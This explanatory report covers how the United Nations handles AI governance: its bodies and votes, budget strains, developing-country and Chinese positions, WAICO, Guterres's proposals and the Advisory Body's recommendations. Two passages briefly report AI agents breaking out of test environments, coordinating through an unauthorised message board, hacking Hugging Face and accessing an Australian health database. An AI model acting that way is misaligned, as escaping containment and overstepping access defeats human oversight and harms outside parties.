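# The United Nations and the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence

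## How the United Nations makes decisions, and where AI enters

Governments founded the United Nations (UN) in 1945 to keep the peace and to cooperate on economic, social and humanitarian problems. It now has 193 member states. Since 2021 governments have adopted, through the UN system, an ethics standard for artificial intelligence (AI), several resolutions and a broader agreement on digital technology. They have also set up a panel of scientists to assess the evidence and a yearly forum on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that societies use to steer the technology. No UN body licenses or inspects AI systems, and governments disagree about whether one ever should.

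Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN's annual debate of leaders in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. What the UN can do about AI depends on which of its bodies takes up the issue, because their powers differ greatly.

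### Who can decide what

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss nearly any question and "may make recommendations" about it. An Assembly resolution on AI is therefore advice, and a government that ignores it breaks no law, though it may have to explain itself to others. The Assembly has firmer powers within the UN itself. It approves the budget, sets how much each member must pay, and can create new bodies, as it did with the UN's scientific panel and its forum on AI.

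Much of the drafting happens in six main committees, and every member state has a seat on each. The First Committee deals with disarmament, so proposals on military AI usually start there. The Fifth Committee deals with the budget, so anyone who wants staff for a new AI body has to persuade it.

The Security Council is much smaller and much stronger. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. All UN members have agreed, in the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council determines that something threatens the peace, it can order sanctions, have states cut off communications or, in the last resort, authorise force. Such a decision takes nine votes, and any one of the five permanent members can stop it by voting against: this is the veto. (Abstaining does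 not count as a veto in practice, although the Charter's wording is stricter.)

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which pass with any nine votes, so it is much easier to get a subject discussed in the Security Council than to get the Council to act on it. France used its Council presidency in September 2026 to raise the risks of advanced AI there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI is a matter of peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

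The Secretary-General leads the Secretariat, the UN's staff, and is appointed by the Assembly for five years on the Council's recommendation. A Secretary-General cannot oblige any state to act, but can convene experts, propose ideas and argue for them publicly. António Guterres, who has held the post since 2017, has done all of these with AI. In November 2026 he called on countries to develop an inclusive global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. He leaves office on 31 December, so the deadline falls in his successor's term.

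The UN system also includes fifteen specialised agencies. Each is legally independent, with its own constitution, members and budget, according to *United Nations Issues* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works on technical standards, matter most for AI. A state can belong to the UN without joining every agency. The Congressional Research Service counts the United States as a member of eleven of the fifteen, but not of UNESCO. UNESCO's recommendations do not bind its members, and the ITU's standards are mostly voluntary unless a government writes them into its own law.

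The remaining option is a treaty, which states can negotiate in almost any UN setting and which binds only the states that ratify it.

### Consensus, votes and the numbers

The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, which means that no state formally objects and no vote is held. This is weaker than unanimity, since a government that dislikes a text may let it pass and then state its reservations in a speech. Diplomats value consensus because no government can later say that it opposed the result. But a few determined states can hold out for vaguer wording until the others give way or call a vote.

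If the General Assembly votes, the Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" for budgetary questions and recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for most other matters. With all 193 states voting, a two-thirds majority is 129 votes and a simple majority is 97. The Assembly counts only votes for and against, so abstentions reduce the number needed. If 40 states abstain, a two-thirds majority takes 102 votes.

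Developing countries usually negotiate together through the Group of 77 and China. The group counts 134 countries as members, including China. One of them, the State of Palestine, is a UN observer without a vote, which leaves 133 votes. In theory, the group can pass any resolution by itself, because it has 36 votes more than a simple majority requires and four more than two thirds.

A margin of four votes is thin, however, and the group's members do not all agree about AI. In June 2026 five of them, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists them among ten new partners. Joining does not show how a country would vote on AI rules. But if those five voted against the rest of the group on a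 question that needed a two-thirds majority, the group would have 128 votes, one too few.

Winning a vote also doesn't guarantee that the most important countries will join a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on weapons exports. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. But two of the world's largest arms exporters remain outside the treaty. Russia abstained and has never joined, and the United States signed but has not ratified it. Any attempt to outvote the countries that build advanced AI would likely face the same difficulty.

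### Who pays, and why new bodies go short

The UN is funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues that members owe under a formula based mainly on national income. Voluntary contributions are what governments and other donors choose to give, often for a purpose they name. Assessed contributions pay for the regular budget, which covers the core organisation and came to $3.45 billion in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) compares this with the US State Department's budget of $50.7 billion.

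The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, the maximum for any member. China owes about 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent. Three of the 193 member states therefore owe nearly half of the budget, while the states that together hold the most votes contribute relatively little. China is the exception, as both a leading payer and a partner in the largest voting bloc.

The present crisis is mainly about dues that members pay late or not at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had arrears of $1.31 billion on the regular budget and $2.95 billion on peacekeeping on 30 September 2026, even after paying $827 million that month. A member whose arrears reach two full years' dues loses its vote in the Assembly. Two years of American dues at 2026 rates would be roughly $4.3 billion, and the arrears total $4.26 billion. The true threshold is probably somewhat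 higher because earlier budgets were larger, so the United States seems close to the threshold but still below it.

The financial controller Jose Navarro describes the effects in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund to meet its September payroll, then borrowed twice more from other accounts, and by December it had nearly run out of cash. An accounting rule worsened the shortage. When late dues stalled programmes, the budgeted money counted as unspent, and the UN had to credit it back to its members, including those that had not paid. The Assembly overhauled this rule on 30 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The new rule eases the cash shortage but does not make members pay their dues.

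The UN's budget cuts directly affect its work on AI. The Secretariat has already lost 3,116 posts, and Guterres has proposed cutting a further $40.8 million in 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). A delegate who wants regular-budget money for an AI body is in effect asking for cuts elsewhere. The new yearly forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, received no regular-budget money. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that it has to rely on voluntary contributions and whatever support existing UN offices can spare. Donors can withdraw voluntary contributions at any time and choose which parts of the work to fund.

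### Frontier AI and the universal body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system at the frontier this year will probably not be there next year, so a rule that names specific systems or sets a fixed size will soon be out of date. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found that the capacity of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) to do software work is doubling roughly every four to seven months. If that pace holds, by the next yearly UN meeting that capacity will be roughly three to eight times what it was at the last one.

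Few countries take part in building such systems. The same panel found that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together about 10 per cent. More than 150 countries have no data centres for AI work, according to ITU figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite.

AI systems can affect countries other than the one where they are developed. In July 2026, a group of agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation describes both cases. The Australian case illustrates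 the problem better, because Australia's government has little say over how an American company tests its systems. The larger fear is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If that happened with a very capable system, any country could be harmed.

There is a good argument that every state should have a voice, but the UN's powers are poorly suited to governing AI. The General Assembly gives every state a voice but cannot bind the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The Security Council can bind states, but both countries hold a veto there, and neither is likely to allow restraints on its own companies that it opposes. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Council is enforcing the peace, and a government could well argue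 that supervising a company on its own soil is such a matter. Binding rules for frontier developers therefore currently need the consent of the governments that host them.

### The main steps, 2021–2026

- November 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- July 2023: The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- October 2023: Guterres convenes the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (from here on, the Advisory Body) to propose options for global governance.
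- March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, a text led by the United States.
- July 2024: The Assembly adopts a resolution led by China on capacity-building, which means help with computing power, data, skills and institutions.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and the Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology.
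- December 2024: The Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI in the military domain.
- January 2025: The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies starts work in the Secretariat.
- August 2025: The Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).
- February 2026: The Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Scientific Panel.
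- July 2026: The Scientific Panel presents its first report, and the Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- 23 September 2026: The Security Council holds its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.
- 24 November 2026: In a Council debate on conflict and technology, Guterres calls for common baselines for frontier AI, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

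### Four views of what the UN is for

Some governments and researchers want the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. At the September meeting, France urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Others want the UN to supply evidence that all governments can use and to connect existing efforts elsewhere, while national governments and smaller bodies make the rules. The United States government rejects global governance of AI, and its science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Some researchers would have the few states that host frontier developers reach agreement first and bring in others later, if at all.

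## The case for making the United Nations the main forum

Most countries had no part in the first international efforts to govern AI. In 2024 the Advisory Body compared seven initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 (a club of rich democracies) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies). It found that 118 countries, most of them developing, had joined none of them. Governments that want the UN to be the main forum begin their case with this exclusion. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that AI will affect every state, so every state should have the chance to shape the rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further and called for a UN convention that would give AI a common legal framework. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) includes both statements.

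The Group of 77 (G77) makes the fullest version of the argument. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered to the Global Dialogue in July, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and argued that AI governance will fail if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. The argument is partly about fairness and partly about the practical worry that rules written in rich countries may assume testing laboratories and regulators that poorer countries don't have. The G77's statement of May 2026 objected to standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in writing, as Dunya News' *Developing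 nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported.

A government also gains little from a seat at the UN if it can't staff it. When diplomats were planning the Global Dialogue, the G77 asked for travel support, interpreters and more time for governments to speak. In a statement in April 2026, it also urged the organisers not to run sessions in parallel, because many of its delegations are too small to cover several meetings at once.

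The group's idea of a main forum is more modest than the term may suggest. It wants governments, rather than companies or experts, to set the direction, and in the G77's statement of January 2026 it asked for "a strong intergovernmental foundation". It wants stronger accountability for AI companies, but it insists on national sovereignty and "policy space", the freedom of each government to choose its own approach, and it rejects any single model of governance. In July it did not ask for a treaty like the one Erdoğan wants, or for a UN authority that could overrule a national regulator.

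### Access before restraint

The Group of 77 calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a Geneva research organisation set up by developing countries, used nearly the same words. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that countries without their own capabilities may come to depend on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data.

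These governments want access to much more than chatbots. The group's list covers computing power, data, energy, research, skilled people and competent public institutions. In July, the group asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with technology transfer and voluntary financing. It also wants help that lasts longer than isolated training courses. It proposed judging the Global Dialogue by how many more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology.

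An obvious objection is that governments with these priorities would use the UN to spread AI and neglect its dangers. There is evidence for this. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The most specific appeal for restraint that week came from Finland and Norway, which called for testing before release, independent evaluation and a study of a possible international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the appeal at launch.

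But countries that want access first don't necessarily oppose restraint. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would control access to the technology in the name of safety. In May, the Group of 77 similarly supported human oversight, transparency and accountability, but said that discussing them is only meaningful alongside concrete efforts to close the technological divide. The group seems to be making access a condition of its support. Limits on frontier developers would have little direct effect on most of its members, since few have such developers, and the group might well support limits that came with a guarantee of access.

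The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for such a bargain. Most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. But in a bargain over AI, the United States and China would have to accept the restraints and also supply much of the technology. Developing countries could offer votes, markets, the legitimacy of a universal agreement and, in some cases, minerals, but it is unclear whether that is enough. The Democratic Republic of Congo mentioned its cobalt in its Assembly speech, and South Africa linked its claim to a role in the rules to Africa's minerals.

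Access and restraint can also conflict directly. Training regulators or building data centres for hospitals creates little danger abroad. Wide access to a model that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous, and a UN majority that measures success by access would find it harder to refuse. The objection is therefore partly right, because the UN's majority will probably agree on access programmes well before it agrees on controls.

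The legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns reach a compatible conclusion in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). They consider access to the technology the one common theme of the July meeting that could produce real commitments. They also point out that the Group of 77's statement, which Uruguay's delegation delivered, did not mention human rights, whereas Uruguay invoked international human rights law when speaking for itself. The group probably did not leave out human rights on principle, because in May it had called for protecting them in AI. A country that speaks for the whole group has to omit whatever its members might disagree about, and a UN text on frontier AI would face the same pressure.

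### China's position

China sides with the Group of 77, but it is one of the two countries whose lead in AI worries the group's members. Its diplomats have backed a UN role since the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. At that meeting, Ambassador Zhang Jun supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu praised the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue as a significant step forward, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework.

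Chinese officials base this position on sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. Ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. He also opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). He was most likely referring to American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. The Group of 77 made a related complaint in April, when it asked the Global Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions that the Security Council has not approved, affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI.

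Sovereign equality suits China because it puts the country on the side of the majority against American restrictions and gives Beijing grounds to refuse foreign scrutiny of Chinese developers. Some of China's natural allies have noticed how strong China has become in AI. Two civil society coalitions told the Global Dialogue that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

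### Is China building a rival to the UN?

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

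Critics see WAICO as a competitor to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, described a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Tanner and colleagues wrote of China's ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN's aims. Under the agreement, it is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended the ceremony and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

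As critics say, WAICO is outside the UN. It answers to its own members, and China, as founder and host, will have far more influence there than its one vote in 193 gives it in the General Assembly. But a legally independent body isn't necessarily a rival to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also independent, yet it reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. WAICO has no comparable tie so far. WAICO also doesn't divide the world neatly into blocs, since Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement only weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

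For now, WAICO competes with the UN mainly over practical help. The Chinese foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, which is the help the Group of 77 wants most and the UN can least afford. At the Shanghai conference, Xi also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If WAICO provides this help and the UN does not, governments may keep praising the UN's legitimacy but take their requests to Shanghai. The charge that WAICO is a rival rule-maker would become much stronger if it began to write standards for its members or coordinate their votes at the UN. WAICO is still being set up, and its 38 members are far short of a UN majority.

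### The Secretary-General's part

António Guterres has argued for a UN role more persistently than any government. In June 2023 he told reporters he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He added that only member states could create such an agency.

He also assigned staff to the subject. In 2022 he appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, as his Technology Envoy. In the Global Digital Compact, member states then asked the Secretary-General to propose a lasting office that would take over the envoy's work and existing resources. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies started work under Gill in January 2025. Its main job is to coordinate digital work across the UN system, but it cannot give orders to the specialised agencies. For example, UNESCO and the ITU lead the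 secretariat of the Global Dialogue, and Gill's office supports them. The office is also part of a Secretariat that is cutting posts, so it is poorly placed to supervise frontier developers.

Guterres's requests have become broader and more detailed. When he opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026, he named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He also proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The Center on International Cooperation reported that by September he was calling runaway AI one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

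On 24 November he told the Security Council what he thought governments should agree on for frontier AI. Xinhua reported three main elements:

- common baselines, or minimum requirements, for frontier systems
- common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, so that governments can compare results
- a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with "credible and independent oversight".

He wanted the companies to be accountable too, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. This is close to what an IAEA for AI would do, but the proposal does not specify which body would do it. A new agency or several national safety institutes with a shared method might satisfy much of the proposal.

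A Secretary-General has no power over states and can only try to persuade them. Guterres has had some success. He convened the Advisory Body, which proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and in August 2025 the Assembly created both by consensus. Governments might have done so without him, but he gave them detailed proposals to work from. The agency he suggested in 2023 has not been created. States have accepted his ideas when these required little of them and left them free to act as they liked. The November proposals would require more of them and restrict what they could do.

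### No successor yet

Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and the Security Council had not agreed on a replacement by 4 December. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gave the results for four candidates in the Council's tenth straw poll, a secret test vote. A "discourage" vote from a permanent member matters most because it may signal a veto.

| Candidate | Background | Encourage | Discourage | Discourage votes from permanent members |
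|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | UN trade chief, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | Diplomat, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | UN ambassador, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | Head of the IAEA, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has the clearest record on AI of the four. The UN trade and development body that she leads devoted its 2025 technology report to AI and argued that developing countries should have a larger say in governing it. Grossi runs the agency that Guterres took as his model. Two other candidates mentioned AI in general terms before the Assembly in August. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026), Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness AI's opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity.

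Candidates for secretary-general have good reason to be vague about AI governance, because the United States and China can each veto any of them. The United States rejects global governance of AI, while China wants the UN at the centre of it. *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) points out that the Charter does not provide for a deadlock. Some diplomats expect that one of the current under-secretaries-general could run the organisation as a caretaker in January. That person would have less standing than Guterres to press Washington or Beijing on the baselines and oversight he proposed in November.

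## The case for a United Nations that informs and connects

The experts whom Guterres convened in 2023 recommended a smaller role for the UN than he now asks for. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), proposed that the UN gather evidence, give every government a place to talk and help poorer countries catch up. National governments and smaller groups of countries would continue to write most of the rules. One diagram labels the UN an "enabling connector" between the G7, the OECD, regional organisations and others. Governments have since set up several of the proposed bodies, so there is already a record by which to judge this approach.

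### Who sat on the Advisory Body

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, and it began work on 26 October 2023 with a twelve-month mandate. Governments and respondents to a public call made more than 2,000 nominations. He selected 39 of the nominees, from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

The advisory body's co-chairs were Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists officials from Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, professors from Beijing and Moscow, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction. All of them served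 in a personal capacity, so they could agree on a text without permission from their governments or employers, but the text did not commit anyone else.

The UN AI Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after it started work. The report set out five guiding principles and seven functions that an international institution might perform, such as scanning for new risks and helping countries to share data and computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* found the principles too general for the UN to act on without further work.

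The members then held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, surveyed about 350 people on AI's risks and received more than 250 written submissions. The final report was a "majority consensus", meaning that the members broadly agreed with it but did not all endorse every point.

### What they thought was wrong

The Advisory Body identified three gaps in how the world governs AI: too few countries take part, the existing efforts don't fit together, and many commitments lead to no action.

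Its evidence for the first gap was that 118 countries were absent from all seven initiatives it compared. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a group of large economies; the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention; a G7 ministers' statement; a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The absent countries included 48 of Africa's 54 and 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European countries and their allies.

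The Advisory Body also found that seven countries had joined all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. This finding is much less informative than the figure of 118, because those countries are the G7 and the sample included a G7 statement, which no other country could have joined. The count left out UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so the 118 countries had some part in agreed texts on AI, but they were missing from the smaller groups, where governments can negotiate in more detail.

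The second gap has become harder to close as efforts have multiplied. The main international standards bodies had published three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but they had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness" and "transparency". Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025.

### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's first recommendation was a scientific panel of independent experts, modeled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The AI panel would publish a yearly survey of the technology's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses such as health care and farming, and extra reports when a new danger appeared.

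The second was a policy dialogue, where governments could discuss the panel's findings and compare their rules. The Advisory Body suggested two meetings a year, one mainly on opportunities and the other mainly on risks. Governments could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents at the meetings.

The third, a standards exchange, was a response to the confusion over definitions. Standards bodies, companies, scientists and civil society groups would keep a common register of terms and of standards for measuring AI systems, and look for gaps.

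The fourth was a network of training centres around the world. Officials could learn how to govern AI there, and researchers in countries with little computing power could use computers elsewhere.

The fifth was a global fund to pay for shared computing, data and testing tools, with money and donated equipment from governments and companies. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", but said it could not guarantee computing power that even the richest companies struggle to obtain.

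The sixth was a framework for AI training data. It would set common principles on where the data comes from and who may use it, and offer model contracts that countries could adopt. It would also promote data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who supplied it. The framework would not create new legal rights.

The seventh was a small AI office in the Secretariat to support the rest, staffed partly by people on loan from other UN bodies.

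| Recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The Assembly created it in August 2025. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. |
| Policy dialogue | The Assembly created it in August 2025, with one meeting a year instead of two. The next is on 3–4 May 2027. |
| Standards exchange | In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments called on standards bodies to cooperate on compatible AI standards. |
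| Capacity network | More than 20 countries have agreed to contribute. |
| Global fund | Guterres has set a target of $3 billion and asked the Assembly to take steps towards creating the fund. |
| Data framework | In the Compact, governments asked a UN commission to form a working group on data governance in general. |
| AI office | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025, with a remit wider than AI. |

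Governments acted fastest on the panel, the dialogue and the office, which need little money. Even these proposals changed in negotiation, and the dialogue meets half as often as the Advisory Body wanted. Its future is also less secure than the panel's. Tanner and colleagues point out that the panel has a three-year remit, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

The fund has advanced more slowly. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, but they did not agree to create the fund. He submitted those options in July 2025, named the $3 billion target in New Delhi the following February, and then sent the Assembly another report. *News*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), describes that report as a request for steps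 to advance the fund. The network has attracted more support, perhaps because countries can offer existing training centres. China and other countries have agreed to contribute, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

It is uncertain how much credit the Advisory Body deserves for all this. It released its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact, which was too late to have shaped the text much. But its members had been briefing governments since January, and their proposed fund appears by name in the Compact, so the briefings probably had more influence than the published report.

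### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

Guterres had invited the Advisory Body to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but the body's members decided against proposing one for now. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted to recommend measures that the UN could achieve within a year.

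The members also doubted that existing agencies offered a model to copy. The IAEA works with a well-defined set of processes and materials, many of which governments control. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. The International Civil Aviation Organization deals with civilian aircraft, which are easy to tell apart from military ones, and almost every country already has an aviation regulator. In contrast, a hospital and an army can use the same AI model, and many countries have nobody to supervise it.

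These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA, but weaker reasons not to create any agency at all. Training the most capable systems takes huge quantities of specialised chips, and only a few well-known companies do it. An agency that monitored only those companies would have a much narrower task than one that tried to monitor every use of AI.

The Advisory Body did name developments that might justify an agency:

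- the prospect that developers would build AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of AI systems that nobody can trace to a person, a company or a state
- signs of "superintelligence", usually understood as AI that far exceeds human ability, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

A future agency might set safety standards, investigate incidents, check whether states meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Until such an agency exists, the scientific panel could keep watch and the policy dialogue could collect incident reports.

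These thresholds are vague, and nobody is responsible for announcing that the world has crossed one. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environments in July 2026, for example, arguably meets the first threshold, which mentions only the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems. Someone who reads "uncontrollable" to mean that nobody can shut the system down would disagree. Under the second threshold, an untraceable system would already be at large by the time anyone noticed it. The members themselves warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. They left the decision to governments, and Finland and Norway's call in September for a study of a possible international institution suggests that some governments now want to reconsider the question.

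### The European Union and the brokers

The European Union is the largest supporter of this division of labour. It isn't a UN member and has no vote, but its member governments usually coordinate their positions. Tanner and colleagues report that at the Global Dialogue in July, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for trustworthy evidence from independent scientists and warned governments against competing to have the weakest rules.

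The EU already has a binding AI law, which probably explains much of its position. It doesn't need the UN to write rules for Europe, and a global text that 193 governments could accept might well be weaker than European law. Shared evidence is more useful to the EU, because other countries are more likely to adopt similar rules if they agree about the dangers. The EU also feels the pressure that Viola warned about, and in 2026 it postponed its law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

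EU governments are not all of one mind, however. France's appeal to the Security Council for common rules goes well beyond evidence and discussion.

Several small and middle-sized countries have brokered UN texts on AI. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica led those on the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. Each pair joined a European country with a developing one, which helps a text win trust from both groups of countries. Spain has also supported a UN laboratory in Valencia that works on making countries' AI rules compatible (UN ODET, *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*, 2026). None of these countries can tell a frontier developer what to do, but leading negotiations at the UN gives them more influence over AI than they would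 have alone.

Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded, have made the most practical version of the case. The two had led the work on safety at the July meeting. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they asked the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct, the promises companies made at the Seoul summit and UNESCO's recommendation. They also asked for a formal channel from the panel's scientists to the diplomats in the Dialogue, a trust fund to help poorer participants attend, and a few trials in which regulators from different countries test products together.

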